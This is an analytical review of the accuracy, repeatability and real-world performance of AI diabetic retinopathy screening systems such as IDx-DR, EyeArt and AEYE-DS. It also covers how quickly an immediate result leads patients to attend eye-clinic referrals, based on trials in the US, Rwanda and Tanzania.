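*Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS Software Device for Automated Detection*, an entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists AEYE Health as the sponsor of AEYE-1 and industry as the source of funding. A second entry there lists the same sponsor and type of funding for a 363-patient trial that appears to be AEYE-3. AEYE-2 drew its participants from the company's first trial. The authors include AEYE Health staff and regulatory consultants, and the company keeps the data proprietary.

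### Why these figures don't rank the systems

There are several reasons to be skeptical of ranking the three systems by their percentages alone. On that basis, EyeArt is the most sensitive, AEYE-DS is nearly as sensitive with fewer false alarms, and IDx-DR comes last. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues draw part of this conclusion, writing that AEYE-DS has higher sensitivity than IDx-DR (93% against 85.9–87%) and higher specificity (91.4% against 89.5%) on the same camera.

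Chance could explain the difference in sensitivity. If the two systems were equally sensitive, a gap as large as the one between 53 of 57 and 173 of 198 would still occur about one time in four. The difference in specificity is no more convincing. The comparison also uses IDx-DR's uncorrected specificity. Its trial sought out people with high blood sugar, and AEYE-1 did not. The corrected figure of 90.7% is fairer and nearly eliminates the gap in specificity.

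A system also looks more sensitive when a larger share of the cases in its trial are severe. IDx-DR found 85% of the less severe cases and 97% of the more severe ones, and about four in five cases in its trial were less severe. If the two kinds had been equally common, its sensitivity would have been about 91%.

EyeArt's accuracy figures are per eye, while the others are per patient. Clearing 86.3% of healthy eyes means clearing both eyes in about 74% of healthy people if errors in the two eyes are independent, or in 86.3% if errors always affect both eyes. Counting by patient can raise measured sensitivity, because a patient with disease in both eyes is still referred if the software misses it in one eye.

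The camera can also affect specificity. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* reports that the same version of the software had a specificity of 86.4% with the Canon camera and 91.1% with the Topcon. That gap is as large as most of the gaps between manufacturers.

None of these trials ran all the systems on the same patients and scored them against the same grades, which a fair ranking would require.

### Repeatability

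IDx's repeat study tested 24 people, half of whom had mtmDR. Of the 235 results, 234 (99.6%) matched the person's usual result. The exception was a positive for someone whose other results were all negative, which might happen when a patient's score is close to the cut-off.

How researchers count agreement affects the figure a lot. If a person counts as consistent only when all of their results match, the same study gives 23 of 24, or 95.8%. The other companies compared repeated examinations in pairs or threes:

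| System | Same operator repeats | Three operators all agree |
|---|---|---|
| EyeArt (per eye) | 93.9% at one site, 93.5% at another | 90.3% |
| AEYE-DS, Topcon (per patient) | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| AEYE-DS, Aurora (per patient) | 99.2% | 95.1% |

With EyeArt, at least one of the three operators got a different result for 6 of 62 eyes. When the same operator repeated the photographs, the result for mtmDR switched between positive and negative in 9 of 180 pairs. These switches, rather than differences in image quality, made up most of the disagreements. EyeArt's result for vision-threatening disease was more consistent, with 98.9% and 96.8% agreement at the two sites.

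These differences may partly reflect the people in each study, since patients near the threshold are the most likely to get inconsistent results. All the studies are also small. The two AEYE-DS studies had 22 and 21 participants, and the handheld camera's 95.1% comes from two disagreements in 41 comparisons.

High repeatability shows that a trained assistant has little influence on the reading once the photographs pass the quality check, but the reading could still be wrong.

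### What a positive result means where disease is less common

A clinic shouldn't expect to match the IDx-DR trial's positive predictive value of 72.7%, because enrichment made the disease more common in the trial than it is in most groups of patients. The following table applies the trial's observed sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at different levels of prevalence:

| Share with mtmDR | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
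|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.2% (whole trial) | 211 | 31 | 79 | 72.7% | 95.7% |
| 19.4% (without enrichment) | 170 | 24 | 84 | 66.8% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 94 | 48.1% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 99 | 30.5% | 99.3% |

At a prevalence of 10%, about 48% of the people with a positive result have the disease, and at 5% only about 30% do.

The other trials show the same effect. AEYE-DS had higher sensitivity and specificity in AEYE-1 than IDx-DR had in its trial, but its positive predictive value was lower, at 60%, because only 12.3% of the people in the analysis had mtmDR. At that prevalence, IDx-DR's positive predictive value would have been about 54%. The effect is even clearer in EyeArt's result for vision-threatening disease, which only 3.4% of the eyes had. Of the 125 gradable eyes that EyeArt flagged for it, 38 (30%) actually had the disease.

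A primary care doctor can accurately tell a patient with a positive result that "the test found something that an eye doctor should check." Saying that it "found diabetic eye disease" is more likely to be wrong than right in a clinic where 5% of patients have mtmDR. A negative result becomes more reliable as the disease gets rarer, mostly because there is less disease to miss. In the same clinic, telling every patient without testing that they don't have mtmDR would be right 95% of the time.

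The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes, which is only roughly true. Specificity was higher among the patients enrolled without enrichment, so a low-risk clinic might have somewhat fewer false alarms than the table shows. With the corrected specificity of 90.7%, the positive predictive value at 5% prevalence would be about 33%. But if the disease in such a clinic is also milder, sensitivity will be lower.

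Prevalence will also tend to fall in a clinic that screens well. Suppose that 10% of its patients have mtmDR in the first year and that everyone with a positive result sees an eye doctor. The patients with confirmed disease then leave the screening program, because IDx-DR's label excludes them, while those who had false alarms return to it. The next year, about 1.4% of the remaining patients will have disease that the software missed, and others will have developed it since. If the new cases bring the total to 5%, more than two-thirds of that year's positive results will be false alarms.

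## Accuracy in ordinary clinics and in independent comparisons

Manufacturers ran the trials that got IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS onto the US market. Other researchers have since tested IDx-DR, EyeArt and several systems that the FDA has not authorized. On photographs they can read, IDx-DR and EyeArt have generally detected disease about as well as they did in their trials. Their results look worse when researchers also count patients without a readable photograph. Some of the other systems missed a lot of serious disease.

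### IDx-DR in Germany, without eye drops

In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested IDx-DR and a Dutch system, RetCAD 2.2.0, on the same patients at a specialized diabetes center in northeastern Germany. Staff photographed the patients' retinas without using eye drops, nearly always with the Topcon model that IDx-DR uses in the United States. The reference standard was an ophthalmologist's examination of each patient's retina through dilated pupils within a week.

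Of 1,716 patients, 571 got no result from IDx-DR. Staff couldn't take all four photographs of 133 of them, and the software rejected the photographs of the other 438. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| IDx-DR result | Has mtmDR | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 165 | 164 | 329 |
| Cleared | 18 | 798 | 816 |
| No result | 130 | 441 | 571 |
| Total | 313 | 1,403 | 1,716 |

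Among patients with a result, sensitivity was 165/183 (90.2%) and specificity was 798/962 (83.0%), compared with 87% and 91% in the US trial. Poschkamp and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 52.7% (165/313), which counts the 130 people who had mtmDR but no result as missed cases.

The lower figure is fair if a clinic does nothing after a failed test. If the clinic instead referred all 571 patients whose test failed, 295 of the 313 people with mtmDR (94%) would reach an eye doctor. But the clinic would then refer 900 of its 1,716 patients, so only about half would avoid the eye doctor's examination.

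Of the 18 people whom IDx-DR wrongly cleared, 16 had moderate retinopathy and two had severe. Its sensitivity was therefore about 85% for moderate disease and 97% for severe disease, a gap similar to the one between less and more severe cases in the US trial. However, 56 of the center's 134 patients with severe retinopathy got no result because their photographs failed, far more than the two who were wrongly cleared.

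An ophthalmologist who graded the photographs alone had a sensitivity of 78.2% and a specificity of 99.4% on the 1,217 patients whose photographs were good enough to grade. The software found a larger share of the disease than the ophthalmologist but raised many more false alarms, although the two didn't assess exactly the same patients.

These patients differed from those in a typical American family practice. More than half had type 1 diabetes, the average patient had had diabetes for about 17 years, and the youngest was six. Thirona, which developed RetCAD, provided free analyses for the study, but the researchers say it had no influence on the findings.

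### RetinaLyze in Danish primary care

The Danish study tested RetinaLyze, which detects only red lesions, such as small hemorrhages, and not exudates or new vessels. Staff at 10 family practices took the photographs without pupil-dilating drops. Specialists examined the patients an average of six weeks later.

RetinaLyze flagged 14 of the 19 images from eyes with any retinopathy, a sensitivity of 73.7% (95% confidence interval 51.2% to 88.2%). Of the five it missed, two showed mild disease and three moderate. The two mild cases wouldn't count as errors at the US threshold. The study had too few cases to show how well the software detects sight-threatening retinopathy.

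The failure of the quality check is more worrying. The software didn't reject any photographs, but human reviewers considered 68 of them (18.6%) too poor to grade. Excluding those images, sensitivity was 80% (12 of 15). Krogh and colleagues report that some staff had relied on the software to catch bad pictures, although they had been trained to check the pictures themselves. The camera displayed each new photograph for only two seconds, and staff had to reopen it for a closer look.

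### Eight systems in the English screening program

The largest independent comparison is from North East London, where the national program photographs patients after dilating their pupils. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on about 1.2 million stored images from 2021 and 2022. The analysis covered 201,438 screening visits by 126,365 people. EyeArt 3.0.0 was the only entry from a company with an FDA-authorized system.

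The reference standard was the program's final human grade for the worse eye. In England, patients need referral if they have maculopathy (diabetic damage at the center of the retina) or retinopathy at ETDRS level 43 or higher. A patient at level 35 without maculopathy would count as diseased in the US trials but not under the English threshold. The researchers counted a system's result as positive if the system found any retinopathy or couldn't assess the photographs, because a human grader would then look at them.

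| Final human grade | Visits | Flagged by EyeArt | Range for all eight systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 131,669 | 26.4% | 4.3–61.4% |
| Mild, no maculopathy | 39,668 | 84.5% | 44.1–96.6% |
| Mild, with maculopathy | 18,620 | 97.8% | 79.5–98.3% |
| Moderate to severe | 3,881 | 99.8% | 96.7–99.8% |
| Proliferative | 1,978 | 99.4% | 95.8–99.5% |

Only the last three rows cover referable disease. EyeArt flagged 98.2% of referable cases, and the eight systems ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Most of the variation came from mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which made up about three-quarters of these cases.

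All eight systems found most of the 1,978 cases of proliferative disease, but OphtAI, the weakest on this measure, missed about 83, while EyeArt missed about 12.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did as well as or better than the program's first-level human graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. This depends on the comparison. The human graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and every system at least matched that. But the graders noticed at least some retinopathy in 98.4%, which is enough to send a patient's photographs to a second grader. Five of the eight systems flagged fewer than that. (The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because their own grades helped determine the reference standard.)

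Few of the missed cases were urgent. Among 18,887 referable cases in people with good vision, each system missed between 5 and 24 that had led to an urgent referral for retinopathy. The program was rephotographing most of the other missed cases within one to six months. An American clinic that tells the same patients to return in a year would not provide that follow-up.

### Differences between ethnic groups and ages

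The IDx-DR trial was too small to rule out moderate differences between ethnic groups, but the London study had 24,479 referable cases. In that study, each system's sensitivity for moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, although it varied by up to seven in older patients.

The gaps are wider for referable disease as a whole. These figures for five of the systems leave out visits that human graders considered ungradable:

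| System | Sensitivity: White / Black / South Asian | False positives: White / Black / South Asian |
|---|---|---|
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 97.8% / 98.5% / 98.3% | 35.8% / 48.1% / 39.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% / 84.0% / 84.6% | 10.0% / 16.3% / 15.1% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 91.0% / 83.9% / 86.4% | 54.4% / 37.8% / 38.5% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% / 80.3% / 82.8% | 32.5% / 23.6% / 19.4% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 92.4% / 87.4% / 89.3% | 25.2% / 26.7% / 25.5% |

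EyeArt and MONA flagged Black patients more often than White patients, whether or not they had referable disease. DRISTi and Retmarker flagged Black patients less often in both cases. Both patterns could arise if a program's scores tend to be higher in one group, because the same cut-off would then flag more patients in that group. This wouldn't explain OphtAI's results, because OphtAI detected a smaller share of referable disease in Black patients without raising fewer false alarms.

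Some of the gap in false positives may reflect real differences in health. The systems often flag mild retinopathy, which may be more common in some groups and counts as a false positive here if there is no maculopathy. Still, EyeArt flagged almost half of the Black patients who didn't need referral. In London, a human grader would check those photographs, but in a clinic without human review, a false alarm means an unnecessary trip to an eye doctor.

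Age made a larger difference for some systems. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90.2% in patients under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 or older. EyeArt's sensitivity hardly changed, but its false positive rate rose from 32.4% at ages 30 to 44 to 56.2% in the oldest group. Human graders also did worse with older patients, whose eyes are harder to photograph.

### Earlier comparisons

*Retinal Physician* describes an earlier English evaluation of 20,258 screening visits, which found that software could replace first-level graders at a reasonable cost if people still graded the positive cases. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later English study of EyeArt, covering 30,405 visits, found a sensitivity of 95.7% for referable disease.

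*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on photographs of 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Compared with the original grades from Veterans Affairs (VA) readers, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%.

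These sensitivities look worse than they are, because the study counted both ungradable photographs and any retinopathy as reasons for referral. About 46% of the visits that the software was supposed to flag had ungradable photographs. An algorithm therefore lost sensitivity when it cleared a photograph that the VA reader had called ungradable, even if the patient had no retinopathy.

The results by severity are harder to explain away. Specialists regraded the photographs from a subset of 735 visits and settled their disagreements. The original VA readers had caught every gradable case of moderate or worse retinopathy in this subset. Three of the algorithms did significantly worse, and one of them flagged only 74.4% of the proliferative cases, missing 11 of 43 in patients who could lose their sight without treatment.

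Lee and colleagues did not disclose which company made each algorithm, so people choosing a system could not tell which to avoid. One of the seven algorithms had FDA authorization, and it must have been EyeArt, since Eyenuk was the only one of the five participating companies with an authorized system. The London study improved on this design by naming every system and including enough patients to compare ethnic groups.

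In a 2018 study, Dutch researchers tested IDx-DR in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System. Krogh and colleagues cite the study as an example of software rejecting photographs that human graders would accept, a problem later seen at Stanford too.

Google's system screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. It had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for vision-threatening retinopathy, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. They also report that its performance depended on each site's workflow, infrastructure and referral capacity.

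### Which results had human review

Most of these studies measured how accurately software reads photographs, not what happens when patients rely on its results alone. Even in routine programs, people often review some of the results. In Thailand, retina specialists reread the photographs as a safety check. At Stanford, specialists reviewed positive and ungradable cases, and the combined process had 95.5% sensitivity and 98.2% specificity. In Scotland, software replaces the first human grader, and people grade only the photographs with suspected disease, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*.

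| Program or study | Review of the software's results |
|---|---|
| Denmark, RetinaLyze | None before patients heard the result, with a specialist examination afterwards |
| Scotland, iGradingM | People grade the positives; nobody has to review the negatives |
| Stanford, IDx-DR | Specialists reviewed positive and ungradable cases |
| Thailand, Google | Retina specialists read the photographs again |
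| Germany, IDx-DR and RetCAD | An ophthalmologist examined every patient |
| London and VA comparisons | The software read stored photographs that people had already graded |

Only the Danish study, one of the smallest, resembles the American model, in which patients get both positive and negative results without human review. In Scotland, people review the software's positive results but not its negative ones. This spares patients unnecessary referrals but doesn't catch the cases the software misses.

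### Why the percentages differ from the trials

The studies differ in what they count as disease and in how they treat unreadable photographs:

| Study and system | Eye drops | Counted as disease | Unreadable photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, IDx-DR | No | mtmDR | Left out | 90.2% | 83.0% |
| Germany, RetCAD | No | mtmDR | Scored anyway | 70.4% | 93.9% |
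| Denmark, RetinaLyze | No | Any retinopathy | None rejected | 73.7% | 90.2% |
| London, EyeArt | Yes | Level 43 or higher, or maculopathy | Positive | 98.2% | 60.2% |
| VA, seven algorithms | Atlanta only | Any retinopathy, or ungradable | Positive | 51.0–85.9% | 60.4–83.7% |

EyeArt's specificity was 60.2% in London, far below the 86% to 91% in its US trials. This doesn't mean the software got worse, because the London researchers counted a patient with mild retinopathy as a false positive even if EyeArt had correctly found the retinopathy.

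Dilation affects how many photographs are readable. Atlanta routinely dilated patients' pupils and Seattle did not. VA readers found 2.5% of visits ungradable in Atlanta and 16.2% in Seattle. Atlanta also trained its photographers extensively and had them retake poor pictures, so dilation may not explain the whole difference.

The camera and the number of photographs can also affect accuracy. The VA used a Topcon NW8, which isn't listed in the US clearance of either IDx-DR or EyeArt, and its photographs didn't follow the standard protocol of two per eye. The companies had a chance to adjust their software to the VA's photographs beforehand.

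The reference standards were all less demanding than the one in the IDx-DR trial. In London, people graded the same photographs as the software, and only 10% of the patients whom the first grader cleared were checked again. If the first grader missed a case and nobody rechecked it, the software's correct detection would count as a false positive. When VA specialists regraded photographs, the original readers' sensitivity was only 82.2%, mostly because those readers had missed mild or ungradable cases.

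Predictive values depend on the mix of patients. RetinaLyze had a positive predictive value of 31% in Danish family practices and 73.6% in a Danish hospital study, where more patients had retinopathy. Some studies choose their patients in ways that make their predictive values meaningless for a clinic. In *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, for example, Grzybowski and Brona (2021) deliberately used a sample that didn't represent the screening population.

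The software also varies between studies and markets. EyeArt 2.1.0 had a sensitivity of 89.7% for referable disease in Oslo, compared with 98.2% for version 3.0.0 in London. Improvements to the software may explain part of the difference, but the percentages in *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* suggest that the Oslo study had only about 29 referable eyes, of which EyeArt missed three. The German version of IDx-DR reported no, mild, moderate or severe retinopathy, while the US version reports only whether it detected mtmDR.

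### Moving the threshold

RetCAD gives each eye a score from 0 to 5, and its manufacturer treats a score above 2 as at least moderate retinopathy. At that cut-off, it missed about 30% of the mtmDR in the German patients with photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues then tried lower cut-offs on the same scores:

| Cut-off for referral | mtmDR flagged (of 267) | Severe cases missed | Flagged without mtmDR (of 1,351) |
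|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer's) | 188 (70.4%) | 13 | 83 (6.1%) |
| 1.02 | 232 (86.9%) | 8 | 234 (17.3%) |
| 0.1 | 250 (93.6%) | 2 | 418 (30.9%) |

Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1.02 found 44 more people with mtmDR and added 151 false alarms, or about three for each extra case. Lowering it further to 0.1 found another 18 and added another 184 false alarms, or about ten for each extra case.

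The researchers chose the middle cut-off by maximizing the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This method implicitly judges how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The index gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity, and the center had about five times as many people without mtmDR as with it, so a missed case counts as roughly five times as bad as a false alarm. In a clinic where 5% of patients have mtmDR, it would count as 19 times as bad. The researchers set the lowest cut-off, 0.1, by hand, after considering local resources and how many missed cases they could accept.

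At that cut-off, and counting everyone staff couldn't photograph as a referral, RetCAD would have referred 766 people and missed 17 with mtmDR. IDx-DR would have referred 900 and missed 18. But the researchers chose RetCAD's new cut-off and tested it on the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They recommend setting the cut-off once, on a representative sample, before routine use.

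An American clinic can't change the threshold this way with IDx-DR because it never sees the score. Even if it could, it would be using a version of the test the FDA had not reviewed. Retina Today notes that commercial systems are approved only for "specific devices and protocols". Under the FDA's special controls, a manufacturer would almost certainly need a new clearance for a change as large as the German one. Those controls apply to manufacturers and don't directly address a clinic that changes the threshold itself, but the clinic could no longer rely on the trial's accuracy figures.

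A clinic has some authorized choices, such as using EyeArt's separate result for vision-threatening disease or taking a second photograph of each eye with AEYE-DS on the Topcon camera. A doctor can also refer a patient whom the software has cleared, which effectively lowers the threshold for that patient but requires human judgment.

European manufacturers already offer a second approved threshold for detecting more severe disease, and six of the eight systems in London had one. At this threshold, the systems produced fewer false positives and found less of the referable disease overall, but some still caught most of the moderate-to-severe and proliferative cases. An American manufacturer could also ask the FDA to clear two thresholds. This would give clinics some flexibility without each having to test its own threshold.

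### How developers have responded

Most developers have not taken part in independent comparisons. Only 5 of the 23 companies invited to the VA study completed it, despite a promise of anonymity, and 8 of 25 took part in London. The maker of IDx-DR was invited to both but appears in neither set of results. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies may have feared poor results. The reason could also be technical, since both comparisons required software that could run offline and IDx-DR normally depends on a remote server.

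Developers have sometimes defended the technology in print. In 2018, Danish retinal specialists judged that automated screening was not yet ready. Verbraak, Schmidt‐Erfurth and colleagues challenged that view in a 2019 letter, *Is automated screening for diabetic retinopathy indeed not yet ready*. Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, was one of the letter's five authors.

If eye doctors miss a lot of retinopathy when they look directly into the eye, as Abràmoff's earlier work suggests, some of IDx-DR's 164 false alarms in Germany may have been real disease. This is plausible, although the German doctors could also consult the photographs when they had them, which should have helped them miss less. But disease the doctors missed could also hide the software's errors, because a case that both the doctor and IDx-DR missed would count as a correct negative.

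## Acting on the result: referral, follow-up and effects on patients

The software's part ends with its result. If the result is positive, clinic staff have to explain it, someone has to book an appointment, and the patient has to go, which many don't. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, cite US reports in which 5% to 51% of referred patients attended within the recommended time.

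### From the screen to the eye clinic

Programs differ in who explains the result. At Mass General Brigham, the result reached both the patient and the primary care doctor within 30 seconds, according to Bonavitacola. In a trial with young people in Baltimore, a study coordinator explained positive results from a script. An ordinary clinic has no study coordinator, so a doctor or an assistant has to make time to explain the result.

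Booking the follow-up visit is a separate step from screening. In one American program that used EyeArt, staff phoned patients within two weeks of the screening to arrange an appointment. Leigh and colleagues report that only 32.6% had attended after three months and 55.4% after a year. These figures don't distinguish patients who put off the visit from those who had to wait for an appointment.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which patients who had not attended follow-up mentioned language problems, trouble with scheduling, fear of the diagnosis and not knowing that they needed to go. A more accurate algorithm would not remove these obstacles. Most of the patients who did attend had a referral from their primary care doctor.

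In northern Tanzania, some patients may never hear their result. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) reports that the country has no widely available postal service and that many older and poorer people have little or no access to a phone. In an earlier screening program there, 42% of the people referred with potentially sight-threatening retinopathy attended. Interviews with 300 patients linked attendance to knowing that retinopathy is treatable and knowing where the hospital is.

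A patient with a negative result still has to come back in 12 months. In the Baltimore trial, staff told these patients that their diabetic eye exam was normal. That is more reassuring than the result, which rules out only *more than mild* retinopathy.

A positive result doesn't necessarily convince the patient either. In a survey after the Baltimore examinations, 66 of 80 participants (82.5%) agreed that their eyes were healthy. Only 56 had received a negative result, so at least 10 of the 25 with a positive result also agreed. They may have doubted the result or taken "healthy" to mean that they could see well.

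### The ACCESS trial in American youth

The Baltimore trial, ACCESS, is the main randomized test of an autonomous system in the United States. It enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two sites of the Johns Hopkins pediatric diabetes center (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). Participants had no known retinopathy and had not had a diabetic eye examination in the previous six months.

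The researchers randomly assigned 81 participants to an IDx-DR examination during the diabetes visit, without eye drops. The other 83 got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, a handout, and a scripted explanation of why the eye examination mattered. The researchers followed both groups for six months.

All 81 people in the AI group got a disease result. In the comparison group, 18 of 82 (22%) completed an eye examination, far fewer than the 60% the researchers had expected. (They left out one person who had also joined another eye study.)

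The trial's design made a figure near 100% likely, because the participants had already agreed to take part and had the test on the spot. The benefit is still real, since sparing patients a second trip is the main advantage of testing them in the diabetes clinic. It would be smaller in a clinic where more patients decline the test or have unreadable photographs.

The second outcome was follow-through, meaning a visit to an eye care provider. Of the 25 people with a positive result, 16 (64%) went within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but that figure comes from the same 18 people as before. The people with a positive result had also just heard that they had signs of eye disease, so it's hardly surprising that they were more willing to go than people who had heard only that they were due for a routine examination.

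When everyone in each group is counted, nearly equal shares saw an eye care provider. In the AI group, 16 of 81 people (20%) went after a positive result, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the comparison group. But the software changed which people went. None of the 18 in the comparison group had diabetic eye disease, so none of their visits led to a diagnosis.

However, many of the 25 positive results were probably wrong. Compared with a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. With 25 positives among 81 people, these percentages are consistent with 10 people having the disease and 15 false alarms. If so, the number of people with the disease who reached an eye clinic could be from 1 to 10.

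The software alone produced the result that patients heard at the visit. The specialist's review was a safety measure, because IDx-DR's label doesn't cover people under 22. Patients in ordinary autonomous screening don't get this review. Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, was one of the trial's authors.

### Immediate results in Rwanda and Tanzania

ACCESS changed where and how patients were examined, as well as what they knew when they were referred. RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda, comes closer to testing the timing of the result alone.

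The 275 participants in the RAIDERS trial were adults with diabetes who had screened positive with software called Cybersight AI. The researchers randomly assigned 136 to receive the result immediately, with a color-coded report. The other 139 received it three to five days later by text message and phone, after human graders had also assessed their photographs.

In the immediate group, 70 people (51.5%) attended the referral visit, compared with 55 (39.6%) in the delayed group. The trial counted visits within 30 days of the patient hearing about the referral, so both groups had the same time to attend. The difference of 11.9 percentage points means about one extra visit for every eight patients who got an immediate answer, but it is quite uncertain (p = 0.048, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 24 points).

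The Tanzanian trial was much larger. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the results on October 13, 2026, in LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). It included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals and compared two complete ways of screening:

- In the AI group, software called SELENA+ graded the photographs, and a member of the screening team immediately explained the result and the referral in person.
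- In the comparison group, a doctor training in ophthalmology graded the photographs later. Patients typically heard the result after two to four weeks, by phone, with counseling from the same script.

Among people with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group and 18.2% of the comparison group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks. Those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days with AI and 36.9 days without it, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

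Under the trial's protocol, British-certified graders decided afterwards who had referable disease, and people with ungradable photographs counted as referable. The denominator therefore includes patients whom the software or the Tanzanian doctors wrongly cleared. Patients who never got a referral were unlikely to attend, so the percentages reflect each method's accuracy as well as patients' willingness to go.

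The eight weeks ran from the day of screening, so patients in the comparison group had only about four to six weeks to attend after hearing their result. Some may have attended soon after the deadline. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks because a shorter period would have favored the AI group even more.

The gain is large, but nearly two-thirds of the people with referable disease in the AI group still didn't attend in time. Attendance was higher in the earlier Tanzanian program, at 42%, but that figure covers only people who were referred.

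### Automated reading and an immediate answer

These trials show that more patients attend when a screening program uses software, but not necessarily because software read the photographs:

| Trial | AI group | Comparison group | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | Positive software result at the visit, counseling in person | Routine referral with counseling, no screening result | 64% and 22% |
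| RAIDERS | Positive software result at the visit | Also positive by software, but heard 3–5 days later, after human grading | 51.5% and 39.6% |
| Tanzania | Software result at the visit, counseling in person | Human grading, result and counseling by phone weeks later | 35.9% and 18.2% |

RAIDERS gives the best estimate of what an immediate answer adds, because the software had flagged everyone in both groups. The difference was 12 percentage points, smaller than the 18 in Tanzania, where the comparison group waited longer and had counseling by phone instead of face to face. The two countries differ in other ways, so the six-point gap doesn't measure the value of face-to-face counseling.

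Leigh and colleagues point out that a human grader, working in the clinic or reading remotely during the visit, could also give an immediate answer. Wolf and colleagues cite a study in which follow-up rose from 35% to 72% when patients got their diagnosis at the point of care. The practical advantage of software is that a clinic can give immediate answers all day without keeping a trained grader available.

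To separate the two effects, a trial would need four groups: software or a human reader, each with an immediate or a delayed result. Leigh and colleagues recommend trials of this kind, which could also test extra help such as calls to book appointments.

That extra help is a problem in the observational studies in their review:

| Study | Attended with AI | Attended without AI | Time allowed | Extra help with AI |
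|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, EyeArt | 55.4% of 92 | 18.7% of 974 | 12 months | Call to book the visit |
| US (Stanford), IDx-DR | 35.5% of 279 | 12.0% of 117 | 90 days | None reported |
| China, DeepDR | 77.8% of 144 | 58.4% of 154 | 2 weeks | AI-generated report with treatment advice |
| Thailand, ARDA | 89.1% of 129 | 70.9% of 175 | Not specified | Text reminders |

The EyeArt study has the same weakness as ACCESS, because it compared patients who had a screening result with patients whom doctors had referred routinely. In China, the software assisted primary care doctors instead of replacing their judgment. Leigh and colleagues also give a comparison figure of 77.3% for Thailand, and with that figure the difference could easily be due to chance.

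The Stanford study is more informative about timing. Patients in the AI workflow got their results within 48 hours. In the hybrid workflow, which combined software and human readers, only 11.7% of patients attended follow-up, about the same as with human readers alone. This suggests that speed mattered more than using software at some point in the process. But the patients in the hybrid workflow may have differed in other ways, especially if the software could not read their photographs.

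(Ansari and colleagues give 69.2% for Stanford's AI workflow, but also describe the rate as about three times the 12% with human readers. Only 35.5% fits that description. The lower figure covers appointments at the university's own eye institute, so the higher one may include visits elsewhere.)

Leigh and colleagues combined the two trials with results by early 2025, ACCESS and RAIDERS, with the four observational studies. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend with AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), and attendance was on average 24 percentage points higher. Results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to the effect at any particular clinic, and Leigh and colleagues rate the evidence as low-certainty.

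A gain of 24 percentage points means one extra completed visit for about every four patients referred. Leigh and colleagues write "screened" instead of "referred", but most screened patients don't need a referral. With the 18% positive rate at Mass General Brigham, a clinic would have to screen about 23 patients for each extra completed visit.

### How many patients with the disease reach an eye clinic

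Suppose that 100 people have mtmDR and readable photographs. At the 87.4% sensitivity in the IDx-DR trial, the software flags 87 and misses 13. The number who reach an eye clinician because of the screening is then

100 × sensitivity × referral completion.

At 64% completion, about 56 people arrive. At 22%, about 19 do. The following table adds other completion rates, and the last column shows what would happen if the software missed nobody:

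| Referral completion | Source of the rate | Arrive, with 87.4% sensitivity | Arrive, with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | ACCESS, after a positive result | 56 | 64 |
| 55.4% | US study of EyeArt, after a year | 48 | 55 |
| 51.5% | RAIDERS, immediate result | 45 | 51 |
| 35.5% | Stanford, within 90 days | 31 | 35 |
| 22% | ACCESS, routine referral | 19 | 22 |

These numbers are an illustration and not a forecast, because the rates come from different populations. The sensitivity is from American adults in primary care. The 64% is from 25 young people in a diabetes clinic, and its confidence interval of 43% to 81% corresponds to between 38 and 71 people arriving. The 22% is from young people who had no screening result. The Tanzanian rate isn't in the table because its denominator already includes missed cases, so multiplying it by sensitivity would count them twice.

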